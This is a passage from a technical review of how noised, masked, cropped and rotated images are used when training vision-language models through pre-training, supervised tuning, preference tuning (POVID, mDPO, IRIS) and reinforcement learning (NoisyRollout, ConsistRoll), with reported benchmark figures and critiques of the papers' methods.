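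Liu and colleagues also use step numbers, although they call their perturbation "Gaussian noise". Their paper shows sample images at several steps but has no formula or table for converting steps into weights. Their best starting step on Geometry3K was 500, and Gao and colleagues also chose 500 for mathematics, but the images in the two studies may not have been equally noisy. Anyone copying the setting should also copy the noise function. The margin for error may be small, since Liu and colleagues' training diverged when they started from step 600.

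Papers could avoid the problem by reporting the image and noise weights together with the pixel scale, so that a reader can reproduce the noise without knowing which table produced it.

### Cropping and rotation

Cropping discards everything outside the rectangle it keeps, so a single crop can remove a whole side of a triangle together with its label. Random masking at the same ratio would probably leave fragments of both. But if the evidence is inside the rectangle, cropping leaves it sharp.

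Rotation changes the right answer to some questions but not others. A triangle's hypotenuse has the same length at any angle. But a quarter turn makes the original answer wrong if the question is which side is vertical or which of two objects is on the left. Rotation can also push the image's corners out of the frame and make text harder to read.

Liu and colleagues tried replacing noise with cropping or rotation in a method that trains on answers sampled from both original and altered images. The cropped or rotated images had often lost critical information, and the answers sampled from them consistently earned no reward. Training became unstable and diverged. Choosing at random between cropping, rotation and noise at each training step didn't make it stable either.

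The paper doesn't give the crop sizes or rotation angles, so the result doesn't rule out trimming a thin margin or rotating an image by two degrees. The result does show that changes routine in image classification can be too destructive when an answer may depend on a single number near the edge.

### Noise against masking

The comparison by Song and colleagues comes closest to a direct contest between noise and masking. Their method uses a damaged copy of the image to estimate how much each token of an answer depended on the picture, then gives the more dependent tokens more weight in training. The damaged copy is therefore supposed to lack the evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with three kinds of damage and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks:

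| Damaged copy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain DAPO) | 46.06% |
| Plain grey image | 49.61% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 189 | 51.24% |
| Random patches, 60% masked | 51.25% |

Song and colleagues chose masking because it had the best average, but it led by only 0.01 points, which is effectively a tie. Noise was 2.0 points better on the logic puzzles in LogicVista and 1.2 better on Geometry3K, while masking was 1.0 better on MathVerse. The gains over plain DAPO overstate the perturbations' contribution, because the full method also replays successful answers from earlier in training.

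The result complicates the rule of thumb that noise preserves the evidence and masking removes it, because a perturbation's effect on the evidence depends on its strength as well as its kind. Noise at σ = 189 worked as well as masking when used in its place, perhaps because Geometry3K's diagrams depend on small labels that such heavy noise makes unreadable.

The grey image came last, 1.6 points behind the other two. Wang and colleagues, using a different method, also found that removing part of the information worked better than removing all of it. In Song and colleagues' case, a likely reason is that a grey image makes every word about the picture, from "triangle" to "12", look dependent on it. A partly damaged image may still support "triangle" but not "12", so it singles out the words that depend on fine detail.

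### A rule for choosing

Diffusion noise is the better choice when the perturbed image should still support the original answer, and random patch masking is better when it should not. The measurements on untrained models support this as a starting point, since noise hardly changed the average scores while masking cut them sharply. The comparisons above don't justify the extra effort of salient masking or a preference for plain Gaussian noise. Cropping and rotation are safe only when someone has confirmed that the answer stays the same.

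The rule works on average, so the next step is to check individual images by applying the strongest planned perturbation to about 50 training examples and reading each question beside its altered image. Noise is too strong for a question if it hides the evidence needed to answer it, and a mask has failed if that evidence is still visible. Even if all 50 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, so a large dataset deserves a larger sample. Random masks change with every draw, so it is worth checking several for each image.

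The images should be at the size the model receives. Shrinking a picture to half its width and height averages each group of four pixels, which halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image that looks unreadable in the editing program may be fairly clear when it reaches the model. Shrinking also blurs small labels, including ones legible at full size.

People and vision encoders may differ in what they can make out in an image. Running the untrained model on the noised copies will reveal questions that people can still answer but the model no longer can. For masked copies, running the model on blank images helps identify questions it answers from the wording. No mask can turn those questions into useful examples of missing evidence.

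## Perturbed images in pre-training, supervised tuning and preference tuning

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a model's training, after pre-training on images with captions, supervised tuning on example answers and, often, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses. The same altered image can help at one stage and harm at another, because each stage trains the model to do something different with it.

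### Dropping patches in pre-training

Many vision-language models use a vision encoder from CLIP, a method OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each image's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. With larger batches, this comparison is harder and the encoders learn more, but training needs more memory.

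Li, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking*, made room for larger batches by dropping random patches. Their method, FLIP, removes the patches altogether instead of blacking them out, so the encoder only processes what is left. Dropping half the patches halves the encoder's work and lets twice as many pairs fit in about the same memory. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, without training on it:

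| Patches dropped | Pairs per batch | Relative training time | Accuracy | Accuracy after brief extra training on whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 | 1.00 | 68.6% | not applicable |
| 50% | 32,000 | 0.50 | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| 75% | 64,000 | 0.33 | 68.2% | 69.5% |

The accuracy gain came from the larger batches. When the batch size was fixed at 16,000 pairs, accuracy was 68.5% with half the patches dropped and 65.8% with three quarters dropped.

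FLIP also did better than the researchers' own CLIP model on every robustness test they ran. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it scored 51.2% against 46.3%. The researchers suggest that masking acts as a regulariser, although the larger batches may also have helped. OpenAI's original CLIP, which was trained on different data, scored 71.9% on the same test, so training data mattered much more. On VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, FLIP's lead after fine-tuning was only 0.2 points.

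Later researchers looked for better ways to choose which patches to keep. According to *Centered Masking for Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024), a method called A-CLIP improved accuracy by using the correlation between patches and caption, but selecting the patches took over 30% more training time than dropping them directly. Centered masking is a faster alternative that favours patches near the middle of the image.

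Dropping random patches does little harm in pre-training because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" usually still describes the image when only half the patches remain. If an answer depends on one number in the image, dropping patches is much more likely to remove the information needed to answer correctly.

### Keeping the original answer in supervised tuning

Supervised tuning raises the probability of a given answer to a question about an image. The simplest way to add perturbations is to alter the image and keep the answer, which works only if the altered image still supports that answer.

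Suppose a bar chart shows sales at four shops: North 40, South 55, East 70 and West 35. The question is how many items East sold, so the training answer is 70. If light grain covers the chart but the East bar remains legible, the model learns to read through grain. If black squares cover only the West bar, the model learns to cope with irrelevant damage. But if the squares cover the East bar and its number, training still raises the probability of 70 even though nothing in the image shows it.

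The training loss for this example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for 70. Suppose that in similar training charts with a hidden bar, the missing value is 70 in 40% of cases, 50 in 30% and 30 in 30%. Unless the model memorises individual charts, its lowest possible average loss is 1.09, which it reaches by predicting exactly those percentages. The model therefore learns to guess well, and because "The bar is hidden" is never the training answer, the probability of that response falls towards zero. Showing the same charts repeatedly also makes the model more likely to memorise them.

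Hiding the key bar isn't always a mistake. If the chart also prints a total of 200, the model can subtract the three visible bars' sum of 130 to get 70, so it learns a sound inference from the example. Hiding the bar can do more harm when the question is which shop sold the most. The bar for the answer, "East", is behind the black squares, and a model that sees many such examples may learn to choose whichever bar is missing.

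In *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on four mathematics datasets with the correct images, with the images shuffled among the questions, and with no images, always keeping the original answers. Shuffling the images lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.6 to 3.6 points, depending on the dataset. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 3.7. The models could evidently learn most of what they needed for these benchmarks from text alone.

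The damage was much greater when they repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5 and general questions about pictures:

| Images during training | VQAv2 | MMBench (general visual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.2% | 66.8% |
| None | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| Shuffled | 46.2% | 26.6% |

Training with the wrong images did more harm than training with no images. Liu, Du and colleagues think the mismatch between picture and text disrupted learning. It may also have taught the model to ignore pictures, since an unrelated picture never helps to predict the answer. Masking a few patches is far milder than shuffling images, so these losses are more an upper limit on the harm from masking than an estimate of it. They do show that training can be harmful even when scores on mathematics benchmarks fall only slightly.

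In *Activating Visual Context and Commonsense Reasoning Through Masked Prediction in VLMs*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) covered an object in each photograph and trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name it. They kept only photographs whose surroundings give a clue, such as a street scene with a covered fire hydrant. On a test with seven options, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 58.9% with supervised tuning and to 37.2% with reinforcement learning.

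On two other tests, supervised tuning lowered accuracy, from 53.3% to 46.7% at choosing the better box around an object and from 78.3% to 70.6% on spatial relations. With reinforcement learning, accuracy was 57.4% and 77.6%. The tests have only 122 and 143 questions, so the supervised model gave just 8 and 11 fewer correct answers. It also improved on two further tests, of relative depth and of matching points between images. The results suggest, but hardly prove, that training a model to infer hidden objects can make it worse at reading visible ones.

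Developers can reduce the risk by screening altered images automatically. *Failure-Informed Image Self-Augmentation for Multimodal Large Language Model Self-Improvement* (2026) describes supervised tuning on images made harder by changes such as adding decoys or obscuring features. The method computes fidelity scores for the images, including one that comes from having the model answer the question using a caption. This check suits scenes better than charts, because a caption may omit a number needed for the answer.

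### Drawing out wrong answers with noise

Preference tuning avoids part of this problem because a damaged image can supply the worse half of a preference pair. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, which trains on examples that each have a chosen and a rejected answer. For each answer, DPO takes the ratio of the model's probability to that of a frozen copy from before training. It then trains the model to raise this ratio for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

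*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion noise to produce rejected answers. Its method, POVID, starts from 17,000 questions and uses their reference answers as the chosen ones. GPT-4V writes another kind of rejected answer by inserting plausible errors into the reference answers.

The other kind comes from the model being trained. At each position in the reference answer, the model receives the noised image and the correct words so far, and the code takes the model's most probable next word. In the researchers' example, the picture shows a knife and a plate, and the text so far mentions the knife. With some noise, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate", presumably because knives and forks often occur together in text. With much more noise, the most probable word is "pixel", which describes the grain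 and is useless as an example of a typical mistake. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to bring out the model's learned associations but weak enough that the picture stays recognisable.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on image descriptions and on POPE:

| Source of rejected answers | Descriptions that mention an absent object | POPE score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 66.8% | 85.9 |
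| Noised images only | 50.4% | 85.2 |
| GPT-4V only | 39.6% | 86.0 |
| Both | 31.8% | 86.9 |

Training with noise improved descriptions, but training with GPT-4V's errors improved them more. The paper says noise improved scores on all benchmarks, but noise alone slightly lowered the POPE score. The model trained with both also had an extra epoch after the GPT-4V stage, which may explain part of its lead.

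### Making the image the worse half of the pair

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn from ordinary DPO without using the images. Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored about as well after DPO with every image removed from the preference data as it did after DPO with images. In most pairs, the wording alone probably distinguished the chosen answer from the rejected one.

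Their remedy adds pairs in which only the image differs. Let *q* be the question, *y* the chosen answer, *m* the original image and *m′* a cropped version. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m',q)}\right)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy, β is a constant (0.1 here) and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The wording is the same on both sides, so only the image can tell them apart.

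Suppose the frozen copy gives the answer 70 a probability of 0.8 with the whole sales chart and 0.4 with the crop. Before training, the model is identical to the copy, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training lowers the probability with the crop to 0.1 and leaves the other at 0.8, the loss falls to 0.626. But it also falls to 0.626 if the probabilities drop to 0.05 with the crop and 0.4 with the whole chart, even though the model has become worse at answering from the whole chart. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore add an "anchor", another loss term that grows when the answer's probability with the original image falls.

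The full method combines ordinary DPO with both terms. These are results on AMBER, a test of image descriptions:

| Model and training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny, untuned | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny, DPO | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny, mDPO | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untuned | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |

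Bunny hallucinated much less, but its coverage of real objects also fell by 8 points, so the improvement may partly be due to mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's coverage hardly changed from its untuned level, so this doesn't explain its improvement. Removing the image term hurt performance more than removing the anchor. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6, Bunny scored 2.96 with the full method, 2.50 without the anchor and 2.36 without the image term.

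The published scores are too inconsistent to rank mDPO against POVID. The mDPO paper lists POVID at 2.08 on MMHal-Bench, a figure reported elsewhere, while Zhou and colleagues report 2.69.

### How damaged the rejected image should be

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of making the rejected image. With the crop they chose, 27.0% of Bunny's responses on another description test mentioned absent objects, compared with 33.7% for a crop of 20 to 50% and 40.7% for an unrelated image. They describe their chosen crop as "cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean either keeping or removing less than 20%. They say the result has insufficient visual information, which fits keeping less than 20% better. The code is worth checking before reproducing the method, because an image that has lost a fifth of its area often still supports the answer.

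Successors mostly replaced cropping with diffusion noise. *IRIS* (2026) compared four kinds of rejected image over two rounds of preference tuning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and measured hallucination on AMBER:

| Rejected image | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| Black image | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| Random crop | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Diffusion noise, step 500 | 17.5% | 11.3% |

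*CHiP* (2025) also found that noised and cropped images worked better than black or unrelated ones. A black image is an easy negative for the same reason that full blanking is a crude signal in reinforcement learning. The best noise setting in *CHiP* was step 500. With less noise, the two images are so alike that it is unclear why one should be worse. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which trains models to describe images for blind users, found step 700 best, though its scores with noise, black images and crops were close.

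These methods use noise to make an answer less probable, while Gao and colleagues use it to teach a model to keep its answer, and both report good results at step 500. Part of the contradiction arises because the same step number can mean different amounts of noise. POVID's β values stop at 0.005, as in the weaker of the two S-shaped tables compared earlier, which gives the noise a weight of about 0.5 at step 500. *IRIS* cites the original diffusion-model procedure, whose standard table gives the noise a weight of 0.96 at that step, which could well be enough to remove the evidence for an answer. The kind of question also matters, because a description mentions many small objects that noise can hide, while a geometry problem may need only three large labels.

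### Aiming at the evidence

When random damage to an image misses the evidence, the model can still read the correct answer, but the preference loss lowers that answer's probability anyway. This is the reverse of the mistake with the hidden East bar. Several successor methods try to locate the evidence before damaging the image.

*AdaViP* (2025) uses one network to list the objects in a picture, a second to segment them, and a third to erase them and fill the gap. It keeps the version that CLIP scores lowest. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses less compute. It generates several random masks of the same size and chooses the one that makes the image's CLIP vector least similar to the original's. CLIP compares the two images without receiving the question, so this method selects the mask that changes the picture most overall.

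*VEPO* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the question to choose which parts of the image to mask. It asks LLaVA-1.5-7B the question in English, finds the 20% of image patches that receive the most attention from its last word, and blacks them out. The model then trains on the same question in another language, with the original image as the better condition and the masked image as the worse. On the Chinese version of POPE, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.731 to 0.766, compared with 0.745 for random masks of the same size. In the reinforcement-learning comparison described earlier, random masks did slightly better than masks from DINOv2, which does not take the question as input. The two results are consistent with the idea that targeted masks work better than random ones only when the question guides them, though each is a single comparison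 and the training methods differ.

The gains came with lower reasoning and knowledge scores in Chinese and French. On MME, a broad benchmark, the Chinese perception score rose from 992 to 1,061, while the overall score rose only from 1,233 to 1,270. The remainder, which measures reasoning and knowledge, therefore fell from 241 to 209. In French it fell from 254 to 216. Fu and colleagues call the drops mild, but they amount to 13% and 15%. In Hindi both parts improved, and the POPE score rose from 0.302 to 0.644. The low starting score suggests the model had trouble with the language as well as the picture.

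*HII-DPO* (2026) is closer to POVID. It removes an object from a photograph to get the model to mention the object anyway. An object detector checks the responses, and sentences that mention absent objects become the rejected examples. *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite aim, and has the model generate preference pairs that should make it more robust to degraded images.

Comparing images is also open to a mathematical objection. DPO's derivation gives each answer a reward that includes a term depending only on the image and question. This term cancels when both answers belong to the same image, but not when the images differ. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that mDPO-style losses leave out the terms that don't cancel. Its method, SymMPO, compares answers separately for each of two images,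 so the terms cancel. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) instead treats the comparison as preference tuning with several images in one prompt. The objection weakens the theoretical case for mDPO's loss, but tests with and without the image term still show that including it reduced hallucination.

### One set of perturbations at three stages

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Matters*, applied the same perturbations in supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO, which makes their study the most direct comparison of stages. They began from the observation that Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, scored 28.5% on MathVision with written captions, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25.4% with the images. (The vision-language model was ahead on the other three benchmarks they tried.)

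They used three perturbations meant to preserve the evidence:

- **Distractor:** the code places an unrelated image beside the original.
- **Mixing:** it blends the original with an unrelated image, giving the original a weight of 0.8 to 0.95.
- **Rotation:** it turns the image by a small angle, such as 15 degrees either way.

Each training image received one of these perturbations at random. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five datasets, with and without perturbation. For supervised tuning, they sampled 16 answers per question from the model before training it and kept the longest correct one. For DPO, they paired that answer with the shortest incorrect one. In GRPO, all five rollouts for a question used the same perturbed image, whereas NoisyRollout mixes rollouts from clean and noisy images.

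The average score over MathVision, MathVista, MathVerse and WeMath rose in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.2 points for supervised tuning, 0.5 to 1.6 for DPO and 0.5 to 1.1 for GRPO. The paper describes the gains as about 2 percentage points, but its tables give relative gains, so a rise from 53.3% to 54.4% appears as 2.1%. One DPO average, printed as 51.7%, also seems to be a misprint, because the mean of its four scores is 52.65%. That would make the gain 1.4 points instead of 0.5. Of the 60 individual benchmark scores, 50 rose, 3 stayed the same and 7 fell by a point or less. The gains are small, but they are unlikely to be pure chance because they are so consistent.

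Three models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained 0.4 to 0.6 points from further training with perturbed images. They were compared only with the same models before this training, so extra training on ordinary images might have produced gains as large.

The researchers also counted correct answers by type of problem. Rotation added 15 correct answers on 1,245 geometry problems but lost 6 on 956 table problems and 4 each on counting and science. Distractors added correct answers on all four types, with the largest gain on science (21 more out of 1,810). Mixing lost 4 on table problems. Differences this small could easily change in a second run.

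The most useful results come from the GeoQA geometry dataset, where they trained with each perturbation separately and added three destructive ones. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points:

| Perturbation | Supervised tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Mixing | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Rotation | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| One of these three at random | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
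| Gaussian noise, σ = 300 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Cropping away half the image | −0.1 | −3.4 | −1.0 |
| Heavy blur | −2.8 | −10.7 | −1.0 |

According to the paper's text, rotation gained 0.2 points under DPO, but its table shows a loss of 0.5. At every stage, choosing among all three perturbations worked better than using any one alone, perhaps because the variety kept the model from adapting to a single kind of damage.

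Destructive perturbations did the most harm under DPO and generally the least under GRPO, probably because the methods use the answer differently. Supervised tuning raises the probability of the stored answer even if the blur has made the diagram unreadable. DPO does the same and also contrasts that answer with a wrong one. The chosen answers were the longest correct ones and the rejected answers the shortest incorrect ones, so a model that can't read the diagram can still tell them apart by length.

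GRPO does not train the model to imitate a stored answer. The model generates its own answers from the blurred image, and if every rollout is wrong, the question has no effect on that update. A lucky guess still earns a reward, so GRPO only partly protects against teaching the model to guess.

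## Mixing noisy images into reinforcement learning

Plain GRPO gets no training signal from a question the model always answers correctly, because every advantage is zero. Noise can restore the signal by making some answers fail. NoisyRollout (Liu et al., April 2025) samples half of the answers to each question from a noised copy of the image, then trains the model as if all the answers had come from the original.

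### Twelve answers from two images

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-7B and leave its vision encoder unchanged. For each question *q* with image *I*, a training step goes as follows:

1. The code makes a noised copy of the image, *Ĩ*. The noise starts out heavy and fades over the course of training.
2. The model writes six answers from the original and six from the copy.
3. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
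4. GRPO's formula turns the rewards into advantages, using the mean and standard deviation of all twelve.
5. The trainer updates the model, pairing all twelve answers with the original image.

The objective, which training tries to maximise, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid I,q)}$$

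where *oᵢ* is an answer, *Aᵢ* its advantage, π_old the model that wrote it, π_θ the model in training and ε the clipping limit. This is GRPO's usual objective without the KL term. The noised copy doesn't appear in the ratio ρ at all. It has an effect only because the model wrote six of the answers while looking at it. The plain GRPO baseline also samples twelve answers per question, so the method needs no extra sampling.

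### The mismatch between the images

The model therefore generates half of its answers from one image but is trained on them with another. Reinforcement learning can correct for this mismatch with a probability ratio. In the documentation of verl, the software library underlying Liu and colleagues' training code, the denominator of this ratio is the answer's probability under the policy that produced it. For a noisy answer, that would be π_old(*o* | *Ĩ*, *q*), but NoisyRollout uses π_old(*o* | *I*, *q*).

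Suppose the noise makes the 12 in the earlier triangle look like 17, so the model reads it as 17 with probability 0.4 from the noisy copy but only 0.01 from the original. A corrected ratio would start at 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. NoisyRollout's ratio starts at 1, so the misreading counts 40 times as much as it would after correction. Clipping doesn't fix this, because it only limits how far the ratio moves from 1 during later updates.

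Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) note in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* that the correction is missing. They also omit it from their own method, which adds noise to the model's internal state instead of the image. One practical reason to omit it is that the ratios multiply over an answer of several hundred tokens, so a full correction would usually shrink a noisy answer's weight to almost nothing. The noisy answers influence training only because the trainer treats them as ordinary answers.

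The mismatch also avoids a problem with supervised tuning on damaged images, which can train a model to state a number it can't see. If an answer generated from the noisy image includes the correct statement that the longer leg is 12, NoisyRollout trains the model on that statement with an image in which the 12 is legible, even if the model guessed the number. The risk is that a correct answer can include text that fits only the noisy image, such as a remark that the label is too blurred to read. Training on that answer would teach the model to write the same about a sharp image.

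The drawback is less stable training, because the updates strongly change the probability of text that the model would seldom write from the original image. Gradually reducing the noise during training makes the answers from noisy images more like those from the originals.

### The signal from one group

Suppose all six answers from the original triangle are right, along with three of the six from the noised copy. Nine of the twelve rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. The advantages are

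$$\frac{1-0.75}{0.433}=+0.58 \quad\text{(right)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.75}{0.433}=-1.73\quad\text{(wrong)}.$$

The six clean answers on their own would all have an advantage of zero.

Jerge and colleagues split each advantage into two parts. Let *R* be the answer's reward, *c* the average reward of the clean half, *n* the average reward of the noisy half, and *s* the standard deviation of the whole group. Then

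$$A_{\text{clean}}=\frac{R-c}{s}+\frac{c-n}{2s},\qquad A_{\text{noisy}}=\frac{R-n}{s}-\frac{c-n}{2s}.$$

The part with *R* compares an answer with the others from the same image, and the rest compares the two halves. In the example, *c* is 1 and *n* is 0.5:

| Answers | Within the half | Clean versus noisy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six clean, right | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Three noisy, right | +1.15 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
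| Three noisy, wrong | −1.15 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

(Rounding accounts for the small difference in the middle row.)

The signal for the clean answers comes entirely from comparing them with the noisy half. Jerge and colleagues conclude that this comparison pushes the model towards answers that still earn their reward when the image is perturbed. That may be true, but the algebra doesn't establish it, because the same algebra holds for any group split into two equal halves, however the halves differ.

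A right answer also gets +0.58 whichever image it came from. With rewards of 0 and 1, the two parts always recombine to give equal advantages for equal rewards, so the trainer treats clean and noisy answers the same. The six noisy answers in this example would produce a signal even without the clean half, with advantages of +1 and −1.

A small clean-versus-noisy part isn't evidence of robustness by itself, and neither is a stable score under noise, because both also occur when a model ignores the image.

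### Noise and other sources of variety

Noise might help simply by making the answers more varied. The usual way to do that is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K at several temperatures, always with twelve answers per question. They then averaged its scores on Geometry3K and five other benchmarks:

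| Images | Temperature | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.8 | 55.5% |
| All clean | 1.0 | 56.2% |
| All clean | 1.1 | 56.0% |
| All clean | 1.2 | 56.7% |
| All clean | 1.4 | 56.1% |
| All clean | Six answers at 1.0, six at 1.2 | 55.7% |
| Half noisy | 1.0 | 58.5% |
| Half noisy | 1.2 | 58.2% |

The best clean run scored 1.8 points below the best noisy one. Mixing two temperatures, the closest counterpart to mixing two images, did slightly worse than using a temperature of 1.0 throughout. Sampling more answers didn't close the gap either. Training with 20 clean answers per question averaged 57.3% on the five benchmarks other than Geometry3K, compared with 58.3% for four clean and four noisy answers.

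They also measured the diversity of answers directly on 256 training questions, using a small text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector and then averaging the distance between vectors. Early in training, noise increased diversity about as much as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 did. Later, both methods produced less diversity than ordinary GRPO. Their benchmark averages still differed by 1.8 points, so the amount of diversity can't be the whole explanation. The kind of diversity may matter more, since a higher temperature makes word choice more random throughout an answer, while noise presumably changes what the model takes the picture to show.

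Another test estimated how much each half of the group contributed to training. Starting from the same weights, Liu and colleagues ran five training steps normally, five with only the clean answers and five with only the noisy ones. If **g** is the change in the weights from normal training and **h** the change from one half, that half's contribution is

$$\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert^2}.$$

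On average over five repetitions, the noisy half contributed more throughout, especially early on, when the noise was strong. The gap narrowed towards the end.

A large contribution isn't necessarily useful, though. Text to which a model assigns low probability tends to produce larger gradients whether or not it is worth learning, and answers generated from noisy images are less probable given the original image. The measurement also covered only the output layer and parts of the last attention layer.

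To test whether the learned behaviour concerns perception, NoisyRollout used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the statements about the picture from 300 reasoning traces on MathVerse and MathVista. Gemini then compared these with the corresponding statements from a model trained with plain GRPO, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the one shown first. It chose the NoisyRollout model's statements more often. This is consistent with better reading of images, but the comparison relies on one model's judgement and doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

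Jerge and colleagues tried to isolate the role of randomness. They added noise to the model's last layer just before an answer began, so it directly changed only the choice of the first token. They compared giving each noisy answer its own random vector with using opposite pairs of vectors, ε and −ε, which cancels much of the chance variation in the noisy half's average reward. The average on five benchmarks was 53.0% with independent noise, 52.0% with plain GRPO and 50.1% with paired noise. The order was the same in a second set of training runs.

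They conclude that the method works because of independent randomness. However, the paired version scored 8.6 points lower than plain GRPO on WeMath, which they describe as sensitive to outliers, and this accounts for 1.7 of the 1.9 points separating the two on average. They also acknowledge that pairing may have weakened the training signal by making rewards cancel within a group. They didn't test whether raising the temperature for the first token alone would work as well.

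It is uncertain how far any of this applies to image noise, which affects every token of an answer. An experiment comparable to Jerge and colleagues' test is possible on images, although they say that it has no counterpart in pixels because a distortion has no exact negative. They are right about cropping, but Gaussian noise can be negated like any other random vector. The effects inside the model wouldn't be exact opposites.

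### How many noisy answers to include

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of noisy answers among the twelve, and averaged the same six benchmarks:

| Noisy answers out of 12 | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.3% |
| 3 | 57.4% |
| 6 | 58.5% |
| 9 | 57.9% |
| 12 | 57.8% |

(The all-clean average is 0.1 points higher than in the temperature comparison because the two tables give slightly different Geometry3K scores.)

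Every mixture beat training on clean answers alone, but the evidence for an even split is weak. Liu and colleagues repeated the even split with four different orderings of the training data. The averages ranged from 57.7% to 58.5%, and the published table uses the highest. The entry for nine noisy answers also seems to be wrong, since the six scores behind it average 58.2%.

The run with twelve noisy answers had no clean answers for comparison, yet it gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 for the even split. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't seem to need a contrast between clean and noisy answers. Noise may help by turning easy questions into ones with mixed results, as in the triangle example. It may also help by training the model on answers it would seldom have written from the original image.

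### Two variants that failed

One variant removed the mismatch by pairing each answer with the image that produced it, but Liu and colleagues found that it did not meaningfully improve on plain GRPO. In their view, this pairing separates the clean and noisy answers and reduces the method to ordinary data augmentation, which weakens the shared reward signal.

That explanation holds only if the variant also calculated separate advantages for the two halves, which the paper doesn't specify. With joint advantages, the triangle group would still produce +0.58 and −1.73, and only the image in the update would differ. A simpler possibility is that updates on noised images mostly teach the model to handle noised images, which the benchmarks don't contain. Either way, the result suggests that pairing noisy answers with the clean image is important to NoisyRollout. The result is preliminary because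 Liu and colleagues published no scores for it and were able to try only a few settings.

Training on the altered image can work in other designs, as it did in the GRPO runs in *Vision Matters*. ConsistRoll, the method in *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the failed variant. It generates half of the answers from the original image and half from a rotated copy, scores them as one group, and updates the model on each answer using the image that answer came from. It uses the rotated copy only for questions whose answer doesn't change with rotation.

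ConsistRoll also pairs each clean answer with a rotated one and gives both a bonus if both are right. (The formula also requires the two answers to agree, but two right answers always do.) In a group like the triangle's, three clean answers would earn the bonus and three wouldn't, depending only on whether their partners were right. Equally good clean answers would therefore get different rewards, which adds some randomness to the training signal. If all twelve answers are right, all twelve earn the bonus and every advantage is still zero.

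The average score on nine mathematics and logic tests rose from 50.6% with GRPO to 52.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 43.1% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version. One test appears to have only 30 questions, since all its scores for these two models are multiples of 1/30. Two extra right answers on that test account for about a third of the larger model's average gain. Both the images and the reward differ from those used with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rotated copies would have helped without the bonus.

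NoisyRollout's other failed variant subtracted a small amount, such as 0.1, from the reward of every noisy answer, to strengthen the contrast. Training soon diverged. Liu and colleagues report that the model learned to tell clean and noisy answers apart instead of improving its perception and reasoning, and that the noisy answers quickly became very unlikely given the original image.

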